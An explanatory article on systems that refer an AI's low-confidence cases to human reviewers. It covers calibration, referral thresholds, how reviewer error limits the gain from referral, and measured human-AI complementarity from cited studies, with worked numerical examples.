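# Referring cases from AI to human reviewers: reviewer error, referral rates and monitoring

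## What a referral system is, and why its reviewer is assumed to be right

A referral system divides cases between an AI and people. The AI answers every case, keeps those in which it has enough confidence, and refers the rest to a reviewer (a person or a panel), whose decision is final. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) lists fraud detection, medical image triage, content moderation and the matching of database records among the uses. People can end up reviewing only a small share of cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an online merchant with thousands of purchases a day, whose fraud analysts review perhaps 5% of them.

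People are slow and expensive, and AI makes mistakes. A referral system can remove many of those mistakes with a little human work if they cluster among the AI's least confident answers and the reviewer does better than the AI on the cases it refers. Researchers have studied the second condition much less than the first.

### One case from start to finish

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents from several companies on clinical audits. One type of audit checks whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent, a language model that can search the patient's record, finds the time of the scan and the patient's earlier level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. It reads the creatinine levels after the scan, checks whether the patient was already on dialysis, and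 applies the clinical standard for kidney injury. It then returns one of four verdicts (yes, no, not enough data, medically ambiguous) and its confidence, a percentage estimate of how likely the verdict is to be right.

Next the system compares the confidence with a threshold. Suppose the agent answers "yes" with 85% confidence. If the threshold is 80%, the answer becomes an automated decision, and no clinician looks at it before it takes effect. If the threshold is 90%, the case goes to a clinician. A verdict of "not enough data" is an answer like the others, not itself a referral. It can be right or wrong, and an agent can give it with high confidence.

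The referral rate is the share of all cases that goes to a person. Much of the literature instead reports "coverage", the share that the AI decides. A higher threshold means a higher referral rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways for an operator to set the threshold: cap the error rate of automated decisions and refer as few cases as possible, or fix the share of cases the AI must decide and make those decisions as accurate as possible. Not every referral rate is achievable in practice. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of 16 systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested, gave only five different confidence values over 750 cases, so only a handful of thresholds would produce different referral rates.

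Many systems answer a yes-or-no question with a single number, the probability of "yes". These systems usually have two thresholds. In Muric and Minton's version, a case below the lower threshold gets an automatic no, a case above the upper threshold gets an automatic yes, and a reviewer decides the rest. Thresholds of 10% and 90% work the same as a single 90% threshold on confidence, because a 10% probability of "yes" is 90% confidence in "no". Two thresholds become useful when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. For example, a fraud team might let a purchase through only if the probability of fraud is below 2%, and block it only if the probability is above 90%.

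An AI is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. How much calibration matters depends on how the operator sets the threshold for referral. An operator who refers the least confident fifth of cases only needs the scores to put cases in the correct order, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) notes that a good ranking is often enough. But if the operator calculates the threshold from the costs of mistakes, the percentages themselves must be correct. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which studied predictions of river temperatures dangerous to salmon, points out that a miscalibrated score can then give the wrong referral rate even when its ranking is accurate.

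A well-calibrated confidence score can still be useless for choosing which cases to refer. An AI that is right on 80% of cases and reports 80% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no reason to refer one case over another. Novel cases are another problem. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, where the evidence fits more than one answer, from novel ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. Ordinary classifiers learn only to tell the possible answers apart, so their confidence can indicate ambiguity but not novelty.

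Small differences in accuracy can matter less than how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In the clinical audits, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76% for human and AI together, GPT-5.4 had to refer 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 had to refer 29.6%. Both referral rates depend on an assumption about the clinicians, discussed below.

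A referral curve plots accuracy against the referral rate to show how well the cases are sorted. Popat and Ive (2023), in *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making*, drew such curves for models that detect Alzheimer's disease from a patient's description of a picture. They removed a growing share of the cases, starting with those the model was most uncertain about, and measured accuracy on the rest. For comparison, they drew one curve for random referral and one for ideal referral, which removes the model's wrong answers first. Ideal referral is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the right answers in advance, but its curve shows how much a better ranking could improve accuracy. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures a system's shortfall by the distance between its real curve and the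 ideal one.

### Triage and support

Popat and Ive distinguish two ways to use such a model. In triage, which is what referral has meant so far, the person decides only the referred cases. In support, the person decides every case and uses the model as a check where its prediction is certain, which frees attention for the uncertain cases.

Support and triage carry different risks. Support needs a human decision on every case, so it can reduce the effort some decisions take but not the number of decisions. Triage reduces the number, but nobody sees the AI's confident mistakes when it makes them. Popat and Ive have the triage reviewer work without the model's suggestion, so that it cannot sway the decision. In support, the reviewer usually sees the suggestion, which creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Should I stay or should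 I show?* (2026) treats the design of support as an information problem, in which the person always decides and the system controls only what that person sees.

Real systems mix the two. The fraud analysts in Leitão and colleagues' example decide only the difficult purchases, but they see the model's score when they do. In Sun, Strong and Noble's *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026), the AI can decide a chest X-ray case alone, refer it without guidance, or refer it with guidance. Anyone judging a referral system should find out what the reviewer sees, because seeing the AI's answer may change the reviewer's accuracy.

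### Origins

The idea of referring cases comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory, with separate weights for errors, correct readings and rejections, where the machine declines to name the character. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave the best possible rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) dealt with a different task, deciding whether two records describe the same person. Its rule labels each pair a link, a non-link or a possible link, and clerks review the possible links. The operator sets the tolerable rates of false links and missed links, and the rule sends as few pairs as possible to clerks within those limits (*Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings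 for Record Linkage*, 2016). Selective classification pairs a classifier with a second function that determines whether the classifier answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to modern neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). In the same year, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel's *Predict Responsibly* introduced learning to defer, in which the choice of cases to refer also depends on how good the reviewer is.

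### The perfect reviewer

Before learning to defer, the reviewer appeared in this work mostly as a price. A rejection cost a fixed amount, and what became of the case afterwards did not enter the calculation. Madras and colleagues showed what the fixed price amounts to. Let *s* be 1 if the AI refers a case and 0 if it keeps it. The two approaches minimise these totals over all cases:

- Rejection: (1 − *s*) × (the AI's loss) + *s* × (a fixed price)
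- Learning to defer: (1 − *s*) × (the AI's loss) + *s* × (the reviewer's loss + a fixed price)

If the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, it can be folded into the fixed penalty for referring, and the two totals become the same. The designer can then choose which cases to refer without considering the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses. This holds for a reviewer who never errs, but also for a fallible one whose loss is the same on every case. Madras and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the harm that can result when the loss varies. A model that screens for melanoma is poor at detecting the non-pigmented kind and refers those patients to a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should have kept those cases despite its low confidence.

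Many evaluations of deferral assume a perfect reviewer, as Yu and colleagues observe. The most common practical reason is probably that the data don't show how often reviewers are wrong. Popat and Ive's dementia dataset has 474 transcripts with one label each, healthy or Alzheimer's. It doesn't show how often a clinician would have been wrong, so Popat and Ive assumed that the human always gives the recorded label. Live systems have a similar problem. Learning to defer requires a human decision on every training case, but Leitão and colleagues point out that fraud analysts never look at most purchases, and the ones they do look at are far from a random sample. Second opinions would help to measure the analysts' accuracy, but if everyone in a team of ten reviewed every referred purchase, the team could review only a tenth as many.

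Muric and Minton deliberately left out reviewer error because they wanted to show how the thresholds, the spread of the AI's scores and the review budget together determine performance, and they argue that reviewer error would have obscured this. They call the extension to imperfect reviewers straightforward and leave it to future work. This is a reasonable modelling step, but it affects the results. When every referred case comes back correct, an extra review can never do harm, so their curves of performance against review load flatten out and never fall. An operator who uses such a curve to set a review budget is assuming the best case, in which reviewers make no errors.

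In record linkage, researchers assume the reviewer is right partly out of habit. *Optimal Estimating Equation for Logistic Regression with Linked Data* (2017) assumes that clerical reviews are free of error, both for simplicity and to follow earlier work. The assumption can also be built into how researchers measure the quality of links. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026) describes clerical review as the de facto substitute for a gold standard in these measurements. When the clerk's decision defines the right answer, a clerk's mistake counts as correct, and software that disagrees with it is scored as wrong.

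Chatrath and colleagues did not run the human review either, but they put a number on it. They assumed that clinicians resolve 90% of referred cases correctly, and they entered this into a formula for the accuracy of the whole system:

whole-system accuracy = (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *h*

Here *r* is the referral rate, *a* is the AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and *h* is the reviewer's accuracy on the cases the AI refers. With *h* at 90% and *a* below 90% at every threshold they observed, no threshold could bring the system's accuracy above 90%, whichever agent they used. They also propose reporting the lowest *h* at which a system would still meet its target, which gives a hospital a figure to check. A weakness of their calculation is that it holds *h* constant. They acknowledge that *h* may change with the threshold, because the AI does not refer cases at random and the referred ones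 may be harder.

The usual way of scoring leaves *h*, the reviewer's accuracy, out of the formula. Popat and Ive's curves for the dementia data plot only *a*, the accuracy on the cases the model keeps. They had a good reason for this. If *h* is 100%, whole-system accuracy rises with the referral rate even when the AI refers cases at random, and it reaches 100% when the AI refers every case. Scoring only the kept cases removes this automatic gain and tests the model's uncertainty estimates fairly, but it doesn't test how well the human and the model perform together.

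In an invented example, an AI would be right on 800 of 1,000 cases if it decided them all. It refers 200 to a human reviewer, 100 of which it would have got right, and decides the other 800 itself, getting 700 right.

| Referred cases the reviewer gets right | Accuracy on the 800 kept cases | Accuracy on all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of 200 | 87.5% | 90% |
| 150 of 200 | 87.5% | 85% |
| 80 of 200 | 87.5% | 78% |

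The usual referral curve shows the middle column, and by that measure referral raises accuracy from 80% to 87.5% in every row. In the last row, however, the operator has paid for 200 reviews and gets more mistakes than the AI would have made alone.

This way of scoring is widespread. Hendrickx and colleagues cite well over a dozen papers that use the accuracy-reject curve, which plots accuracy on the non-rejected cases against the rejection rate. Even the measure they describe as evaluating the model "as a whole" counts a case as a success if the AI keeps it and is right, or rejects it and would have been wrong, whether or not anyone then corrects the mistake. On another dataset, of hospital discharge notes with several human labels each, Popat and Ive scored all the cases, using a simulated reviewer who was right about 90% of the time. The upward slope they had found on the kept cases disappeared.

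## How much referral gains when the reviewer makes mistakes

Referral raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI on the referred cases. The formula that Chatrath and colleagues used for whole-system accuracy, with *r*, *a* and *h* defined as before, also gives the size of the gain. Calculating the gain over an AI working alone also requires *m*, the accuracy the AI would have had on the referred cases if it had decided them itself.

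- AI alone: (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *m*
- With referral: (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *h*

The AI decides the kept cases either way, so they cancel when one subtracts the first line from the second. What remains is the gain:

system accuracy = AI-alone accuracy + *r* × (*h* − *m*)

In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, *r* is 20% and *m* is 50%. A reviewer who gets 75% of the referred cases right therefore adds 20% × (75% − 50%), or 5 percentage points, and one who gets 40% right takes away 2.

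If the reviewer is perfect (*h* = 1), the gain is *r* × (1 − *m*), the share of all cases that the AI refers and would have got wrong. A fallible reviewer achieves only a fraction of that gain, (*h* − *m*) / (1 − *m*), which can be small even for a good reviewer. If the AI would be right on 85% of the referred cases and the reviewer is right on 88%, the gain is one fifth of what a perfect reviewer would bring.

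The gain from referral depends on how accurate the reviewer and the AI are on the referred cases. Referral can therefore improve or harm the system whether the reviewer is more or less accurate than the AI overall. To break even, the reviewer must match the AI's accuracy on the referred cases, *m*. Raising the threshold adds cases on which the AI was more confident, so *m* rises if the AI tends to be right more often when it is more confident.

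### Ten thousand cases a day

Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases a day and sorts them into three groups by its confidence. The accuracies below are invented, but they follow a common pattern in which the reviewer's accuracy varies less between groups than the AI's does.

| AI's confidence | Cases | AI right | Reviewer right | AI's mistakes | Reviewer's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,000 | 98% | 95% | 140 | 350 |
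| Medium | 2,000 | 85% | 88% | 300 | 240 |
| Low | 1,000 | 60% | 75% | 400 | 250 |
| All | 10,000 | 91.6% | 91.6% | 840 | 840 |

Over the whole day the AI and the reviewer are equally accurate. Someone who knew only the bottom row might conclude that it makes no difference who decides. But the number of mistakes depends heavily on which cases the AI refers:

| Cases referred | Referral rate | Mistakes with this reviewer | Mistakes with a perfect reviewer |
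|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 840 | 840 |
| Low | 10% | 690 | 440 |
| Low and medium | 30% | 630 | 140 |
| All | 100% | 840 | 0 |

The formula gives the same results. Referring the low group gains 10% × (75% − 60%), or 1.5 points, which is 150 fewer mistakes in 10,000 cases. For the low and medium groups together, *h* is 83.7% and *m* is 76.7%, so the gain is 30% × 7%, or 2.1 points.

With a perfect reviewer, each increase in the referral rate reduces mistakes, so the operator should refer as many cases as the budget allows. With the fallible reviewer, the best of these four policies is to refer 30% of cases, and referring more adds mistakes. Every 100 reviews remove 15 mistakes in the low group and 3 in the medium group, but add 3 in the high group. An operator who assumed a perfect reviewer would expect them to remove 40, 15 and 2 mistakes respectively. That operator would overestimate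 the benefit by a factor of about 2.7 in the low group and 5 in the medium group, and would wrongly expect fewer mistakes in the high group.

An operator can easily miss the harm. Suppose the AI refers the low group, the medium group and a random half of the high group. There are then 735 mistakes, 105 fewer than the AI would make alone, so the policy looks successful in a before-and-after comparison. But the last 3,500 reviews each day have added 105 mistakes. To find where to stop referring cases, the operator has to compare the reviewer with the AI on the cases added by the latest threshold change, not on all referred cases.

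The standard rule in learning to defer makes this comparison case by case. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), which concerns AI systems that settle bets on real-world events, gives the rule as referring a case when the expert's probability of being right is higher than the model's confidence in its own best answer. In the example, the rule refers the medium group (88% against 85%) and leaves the high group with the model (95% against 98%).

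The rule requires the reviewer's accuracy on cases of that kind, and it can go wrong if an operator uses the reviewer's overall accuracy instead. For example, if the reviewer got only 80% of the medium group right, overall accuracy would still be 90%. Since that is higher than the AI's 85%, the operator would refer the medium group and add 100 mistakes a day.

Reviewer accuracy can matter as much as the accuracy of the AI that selects the cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system in which an AI flags suspected errors in payments under SNAP, the US food-aid programme, and people then check the flags. In the main version, the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flags. With either rate lowered to 60% and the other kept at 80%, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing flagged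 cases alone. In both cases, the share of detectable errors that reviewers corrected fell from 64% to 48%. An agency could therefore gain as much from training its reviewers as from buying a better model.

### The gain with real reviewers

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured all the quantities in the formula with real people. The task, taken from the company's evaluation of its own models, was to decide whether a sentence written by its language model, Gemini, is factually accurate. The test set had 1,918 sentences, each with a reference label from high-quality raters.

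The AI in this experiment was a fact-checking model that broke each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a rating. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common rating as its answer. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that rating. The reviewers were 475 people from Prolific, a service that recruits participants for online studies. Prolific had screened them for general competence, not for skill at checking facts. They worked without help from the AI, and together they rated every sentence, including those the AI was confident about, so the researchers could compare people and AI at any confidence threshold.

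Sentences received 5.5 ratings on average, and the researchers used the most common rating as the human answer. These majority votes were right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for single ratings and 87.7% for the AI alone.

With the threshold at 62% confidence, the AI referred 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the set. The AI would have been right on 60.5% of them, and the human votes were right on 71.3%. The formula gives a gain of 14.6% × 10.8%, or 1.6 points, which raises overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, the figure Jain and colleagues measured. This match only checks the arithmetic, because the formula holds by definition. The experiment's contribution is the measured gap between *h* and *m*.

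A perfect reviewer would have raised the total by 5.8 points, to about 93.5%. The real reviewers raised it by 1.6 points, a little over a quarter of that. The sentences that were hard for the AI were also harder than average for people. Estimating the gain from the accuracy of human votes on the whole set, 80.6%, would therefore have given 2.9 points, which is too high.

Each extra right answer took roughly two hours of human work. The votes got about 30 more sentences right than the AI would have. At 5.5 ratings each, the 280 sentences take about 1,540 ratings, or some 50 for each net correction, and the participants made about 25 ratings an hour. A single rater per sentence would keep most of the benefit with less than a fifth of the labour. In a later round, single unassisted raters were right on 69.3% of these sentences, which by the formula would still give a gain of 1.3 points, though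 these later raters may have had more practice.

The gain in the experiment also peaked and then reversed. Referral beat the AI alone over a range of thresholds below 74%. The AI's confidence was 75% or lower on 611 sentences, so the advantage had gone by the time the AI referred about a third of the set. Between the 280th sentence and that point, human votes lost about as many right answers as they had gained on the first 280. When people decided every sentence, accuracy was 80.6%, 7 points below the AI alone.

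Two features of the experiment limit how well the result generalizes. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best on these same sentences, and they acknowledge that they had no separate data for setting it. A threshold chosen this way usually does a little worse on new cases. The gain over the AI alone was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but it was measured on only 280 sentences. The human ratings also came from a panel whose members rated separately, which many workplaces cannot afford. Jain and colleagues later raised the total to 91.3% by showing raters the evidence that the AI had found.

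### When reviewer and AI find the same cases hard

The AI's accuracy on the sentences it referred was 27 points below its average, while human accuracy on them was 9 points below the human average. Referral helped because the AI's accuracy fell further. If both had fallen equally, people would have been less accurate than the AI on those sentences, as they were on average.

In an experiment on hospital discharge notes, Popat and Ive simulated a reviewer who has difficulty with much the same cases as the AI. Several teams of experts had labelled the 813 notes for depression, and the teams disagreed on about 10% of them. Popat and Ive treated the majority label as correct and had the simulated reviewer always give the minority label, so it was wrong on every disputed note and right on all the others. The AI, an ensemble of recurrent neural networks (an older design for processing text), was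 also right about 90% of the time. The referral curve was flat over all the notes, although it rose when Popat and Ive counted only those the AI kept.

The paper attributes the flat curve partly to the AI and the reviewer having similar accuracy, but similar overall accuracy would not produce a flat curve on its own. The rising curve on the kept notes means that the AI was less accurate than its average on the referred notes. A reviewer who stayed at 90% on those notes would have produced a gain. The flat curve suggests that the reviewer was also less accurate on them, because the AI was often uncertain about the notes on which the experts disagreed.

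Popat and Ive then changed the rule for choosing cases. They subtracted the human disagreement on each note from the model uncertainty and referred the notes with the highest difference, whereas the old rule used model uncertainty alone. The gain formula shows why this could work. If model uncertainty estimates the AI's chance of being wrong, 1 − *m*, and disagreement estimates the reviewer's chance of being wrong, 1 − *h*, then their difference estimates *h* − *m*. Under the new rule, performance rose at referral rates up to 20%. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, improved by 5.5%. Popat and Ive compare this with 3% under the old rule, but the 3% seems to come from the curve for kept notes alone, so the two figures do not measure the same thing.

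This result is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. The rule used the actual disagreement between the experts, which is known only after several experts have labelled the case. Popat and Ive wanted to predict this disagreement from the text but had only 73 disputed notes to learn from, too few for reliable estimates. The simulated reviewer also erred on exactly those disputed notes, so the rule's input showed exactly where the reviewer would fail. The rule also gives model and human uncertainty equal weight, which assumes that the model and the human are about equally accurate.

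The rule also lets the AI keep "grey cases", those on which doctors disagree, whenever it is confident about them. Popat and Ive warn that this confidence may come from a simplistic way of reaching the answer. They suggest that an operator could instead add the two uncertainties, which would send people the cases that are difficult for both the AI and doctors. According to the formula, this may gain little accuracy, but a hospital might still prefer it if it wants a doctor to be responsible for every contested diagnosis.

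### What shared errors change

For a fixed set of referred cases, the gain from referral depends on how many mistakes the AI and the reviewer each make, not on how many they share. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, express the gain as the number of AI mistakes the reviewer corrects minus the number of correct AI answers the reviewer changes to wrong ones. In the low-confidence group of the 10,000-case example, the AI makes 400 mistakes and the reviewer 250. The table shows two ways these mistakes could overlap.

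| Mistakes in common | AI mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain | Mistakes left by an oracle router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 100 |
| 250 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 250 |

The net gain is 150 in both rows because it depends only on the two accuracies. The overlap in errors affects how much a better choice of cases could achieve. An oracle router is a hypothetical rule that picks the right answer whenever either the reviewer or the AI has it. In the first row, which shows the overlap chance would produce if the errors were independent, this rule would leave only 100 mistakes, fewer than sending the whole group to the reviewer. In the second row it would bring no improvement, because the reviewer is already right on every case that either of them gets right.

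Shared errors also reduce the gain from referral through *h*. If cases vary in difficulty, the reviewer will tend to do worse on the cases the AI refers. In the 10,000-case example, if the reviewer's and the AI's errors are independent within each confidence group, both are wrong on 7 cases in the high group, 36 in the medium group and 100 in the low group, or 143 in total. Each is wrong on 8.4% of all cases, so if their errors were independent across the whole day, both would be wrong on only about 71. The variation in difficulty alone doubles the number of shared errors, even with neither influencing the other.

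In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) describe a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Amoei and colleagues see a parallel in breast screening, where lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. They point out that two models can each be 90% accurate even if one fails exactly where clinicians fail and the other catches what clinicians miss. A hospital that compares the models only on accuracy cannot tell which one would catch its clinicians' mistakes.

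The measured overlap in errors varies widely between tasks, but people tend to share fewer errors with an AI than a second AI does. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked people and four AI models to tell real from synthetic images in legal evidence, and recorded who was right on each of 999 images. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two raters were right on exactly the same images, the models' results correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84, and people's results correlated with each model's at 0.26 to 0.34. Shi and colleagues found a smaller difference on AI safety tasks, with 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between two models. These results favour a human reviewer over a second model of similar accuracy, because the human is right on more of the cases that the first model gets wrong. This advantage does not make up for much lower human accuracy on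 the referred cases.

An oracle router is the upper limit for rules that choose between two finished answers, but the reviewer and the AI may have different information that is more useful combined. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the example of a machine that reads a patient's vital signs and an expert who takes the patient's spoken history. A referral rule picks either the machine's prediction or the expert's, so its expected accuracy on a case is a weighted average of theirs. A system that predicted from both the vital signs and the history could be more accurate than either the machine or the expert. Referral gives up this possible gain so that the expert doesn't have to review most of the cases.

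### Why good confidence scores cannot guarantee a gain

An operator who relies on calibration still needs to measure *h* and *m*. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that a sensible rule for choosing between the AI and the reviewer can do harm, even if the AI is right 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 90% and the reviewer can also say how sure they are.

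Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns yes-or-no questions on which two or more agents, human or machine, each give a calibrated probability. A collaboration rule is any fixed function that turns those probabilities into a yes or a no. Examples include averaging the probabilities, following the most confident agent, and referring every case on which the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate agent, whatever the cases are like. This is a weak requirement, since a reliable rule need not improve on any agent. Yet they proved that the only reliable rules are those that always follow the same agent, with one exception for complete certainty.

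A small invented example, built in the way their proof suggests, shows how calibrated confidence can mislead. Reviewer and AI each judge 100 cases:

| Cases | Reviewer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% sure, wrong | 80% sure, right |
| 4 | 80% sure, right | 90% sure, wrong |
| 1 | 80% sure, wrong | certain, right |
| 1 | certain, right | 80% sure, wrong |
| 36 | 90% sure, right | certain, right |
| 36 | certain, right | 90% sure, right |
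| 18 | certain, right | certain, right |

The AI and the reviewer are both perfectly calibrated. Each is 90% sure on 40 cases and right on 36 of them, and 80% sure on 5 cases and right on 4. Each is right on 95 cases overall. If the AI refers every case on which it is less than 85% sure, it refers five. The reviewer gets only one of these right, whereas the AI would have got four right. In the formula, *r* is 5%, *h* is 20% and *m* is 80%, so the system loses 3 points and ends at 92%, below the 95% that either achieves alone. Following whichever of the two is more confident on each case also gives 92%.

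A calibrated agent's confidence matches its accuracy on average across all the cases where it reports that confidence, but not necessarily across those where the other agent disagrees. In the example, the reviewer is right in nine out of ten cases when 90% sure, but wrong in every such case where the AI gives the opposite answer with 80% confidence. A confidence score doesn't show this because it describes only one agent.

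The exception is complete certainty, because a calibrated agent that reports 100% is always right. It is therefore safe to follow one agent by default and let the other overrule it only when certain. In the table, following the reviewer except when the AI is certain gives 96 right answers, more than either gets alone. Peng and colleagues cite sports, where officials sometimes leave line calls in tennis and offside calls in football to a machine when it is certain. The exception is narrow in practice, because an AI that is right on 98% of its high-confidence cases does not qualify, and no finite number of checks can establish that an AI is never wrong.

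The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible set of cases. It does not imply that referral usually fails, because the sets that defeat a given rule may be rare. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to questions with more than two answers, and which restrictions on the cases would make useful rules safe. The result also depends on how answers are scored. If an agent may report a probability, and the penalty is the squared distance from the truth, then averaging the probabilities never does worse than the worst agent. Better results are also possible with other kinds of output. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that when people and AI jointly produce a short list of possible answers, their lists outperform those of either alone.

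Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which methods for combining judgements succeed. One is that the judgements are independent, as in the classic result that a majority of independent jurors, each more likely right than wrong, is more accurate than any one of them. Nobody can generally ensure that a person's judgements are independent of an AI's.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied a related condition for numerical forecasts. They proved that a person is sure to benefit from an AI of unknown quality if its forecasts have a minimum relationship to the truth and its errors do not rise and fall with the person's own. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a better AI or a less accurate person. In their data, the correlation between human and GPT-5 errors was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22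 on questions about the results of social-science experiments. Part of the 0.96 is probably unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Their cautious method of combining the forecasts did not measurably improve accuracy on future events, and it reduced the squared error by about 3% on the experiments.

The other condition is that the operator knows how the AI and the reviewer behave jointly, which requires data on cases that both have judged and that have a known right answer. With such data, the operator can estimate *h* and *m* at each threshold instead of inferring them from confidence scores. Jain and colleagues could find the point where referral stopped helping only because their raters had also judged the sentences that the AI would have kept.

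## Measuring reviewers on the cases they will be sent

A reviewer's average accuracy over all cases is a poor guide to *h*, because the AI refers the harder cases. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, human accuracy was 9 points lower on the referred sentences than on the whole set. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop. More than 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered questions on subjects ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The participants' majority vote was right on 49.9% of the test questions, and individual participants were right on 43.5%. On the questions where the model was least confident (roughly the bottom tenth of most datasets), human accuracy was 28.4% and the model's was 37.7%.

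Referring those questions to humans would have lost 9 points, although an operator who compared the model's 37.7% on them with the human average of 49.9% would have expected a gain of 12.

### Opportunity and risk

Even the right value of *h* combines two different abilities. A reviewer can agree with the AI when it is right, which changes nothing, or correct it when it is wrong. Shi and colleagues separate the cases where the reviewer's decision makes a difference into two groups:

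- Opportunity is the share of cases on which the human is right and the AI is wrong.
- Risk is the share on which the human is wrong and the AI is right.

On any set of referred cases, opportunity minus risk equals *h* − *m*, the gain per referred case.

Shi and colleagues measured both on 3,957 items from eight datasets that resemble the work of overseeing AI. In one dataset, the judge decides whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, and in another, whether an AI assistant's last message is deceptive. The human judges were 416 people recruited through Prolific. They gave 35,613 judgements in three conditions, one without help and two with different kinds of AI assistance. Three people rated each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The AI answers came from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

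The table shows the results for Sonnet and for people working without help. The paper reports the opportunity, the risk and the two overall accuracies, and the remaining cells follow from these by subtraction.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| All items | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

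Referring every item would have lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, because the opportunity (items only people got right) was 12.7% of the total and the risk (items only Sonnet got right) was 15.5%. An oracle router would have reached 78.0% by referring all of the former and none of the latter. People were right on 62.5% of items overall, but on 76% of those Sonnet got right and only 37% of those it got wrong. If human and AI errors had been independent, people would have been right on 62.5% of Sonnet's mistakes too, and the opportunity would have been 21.7% of all items.

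The 12.7% does not predict the figure for other tasks, because Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which both people and AI make mistakes. They included only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected several because the model was nearly perfect, including one on which it scored 96%. When an AI is 96% accurate, the opportunity cannot exceed 4%.

The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. On household tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. Sonnet did better on safe tasks, correctly accepting 15 that people refused, while people accepted 1 that Sonnet refused. A hospital or bank would want the same breakdown for its own reviewers, since a reviewer who catches dangerous errors may be worth having even if they add some false alarms.

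### Why the tested rules missed the opportunity

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. For each one, they chose the routing rule that scored best on the test items, which overstates how well the rules perform. Even so, the chosen rules scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the human or AI alone. Some combinations helped slightly. Over all 3,163 test items, the best rule for routing between Sonnet and unassisted people was right on 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for an oracle router.

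The confidence scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to find the human corrections. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time. For Gemini the figure was 68%, and chance would give 50%. One rule, fitted to Gemini's answers, chose the AI on every item and so missed all 418 available human corrections.

Many of the corrections were also on items where the AI was confidently wrong. Sonnet answered each question five times, and on 39 unsafe household tasks it gave the same wrong answer every time while people were right. A system that refers only low-confidence cases would not send those tasks to the reviewers who could correct them. An operator should therefore calculate opportunity and risk on the cases the planned threshold would refer, rather than on a general sample.

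Reviewers have to be measured separately on each task, because the same referral rule can add right answers on one task and lose them on another. Suppose items are referred when Sonnet's five answers are split, with at most three in agreement. In CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 33 of these items, and the reverse was true on 17, so referral would have gained 16 right answers. In a set of reasoning problems the counts were 11 and 17, so referral would have lost 6.

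### Testing reviewers under working conditions

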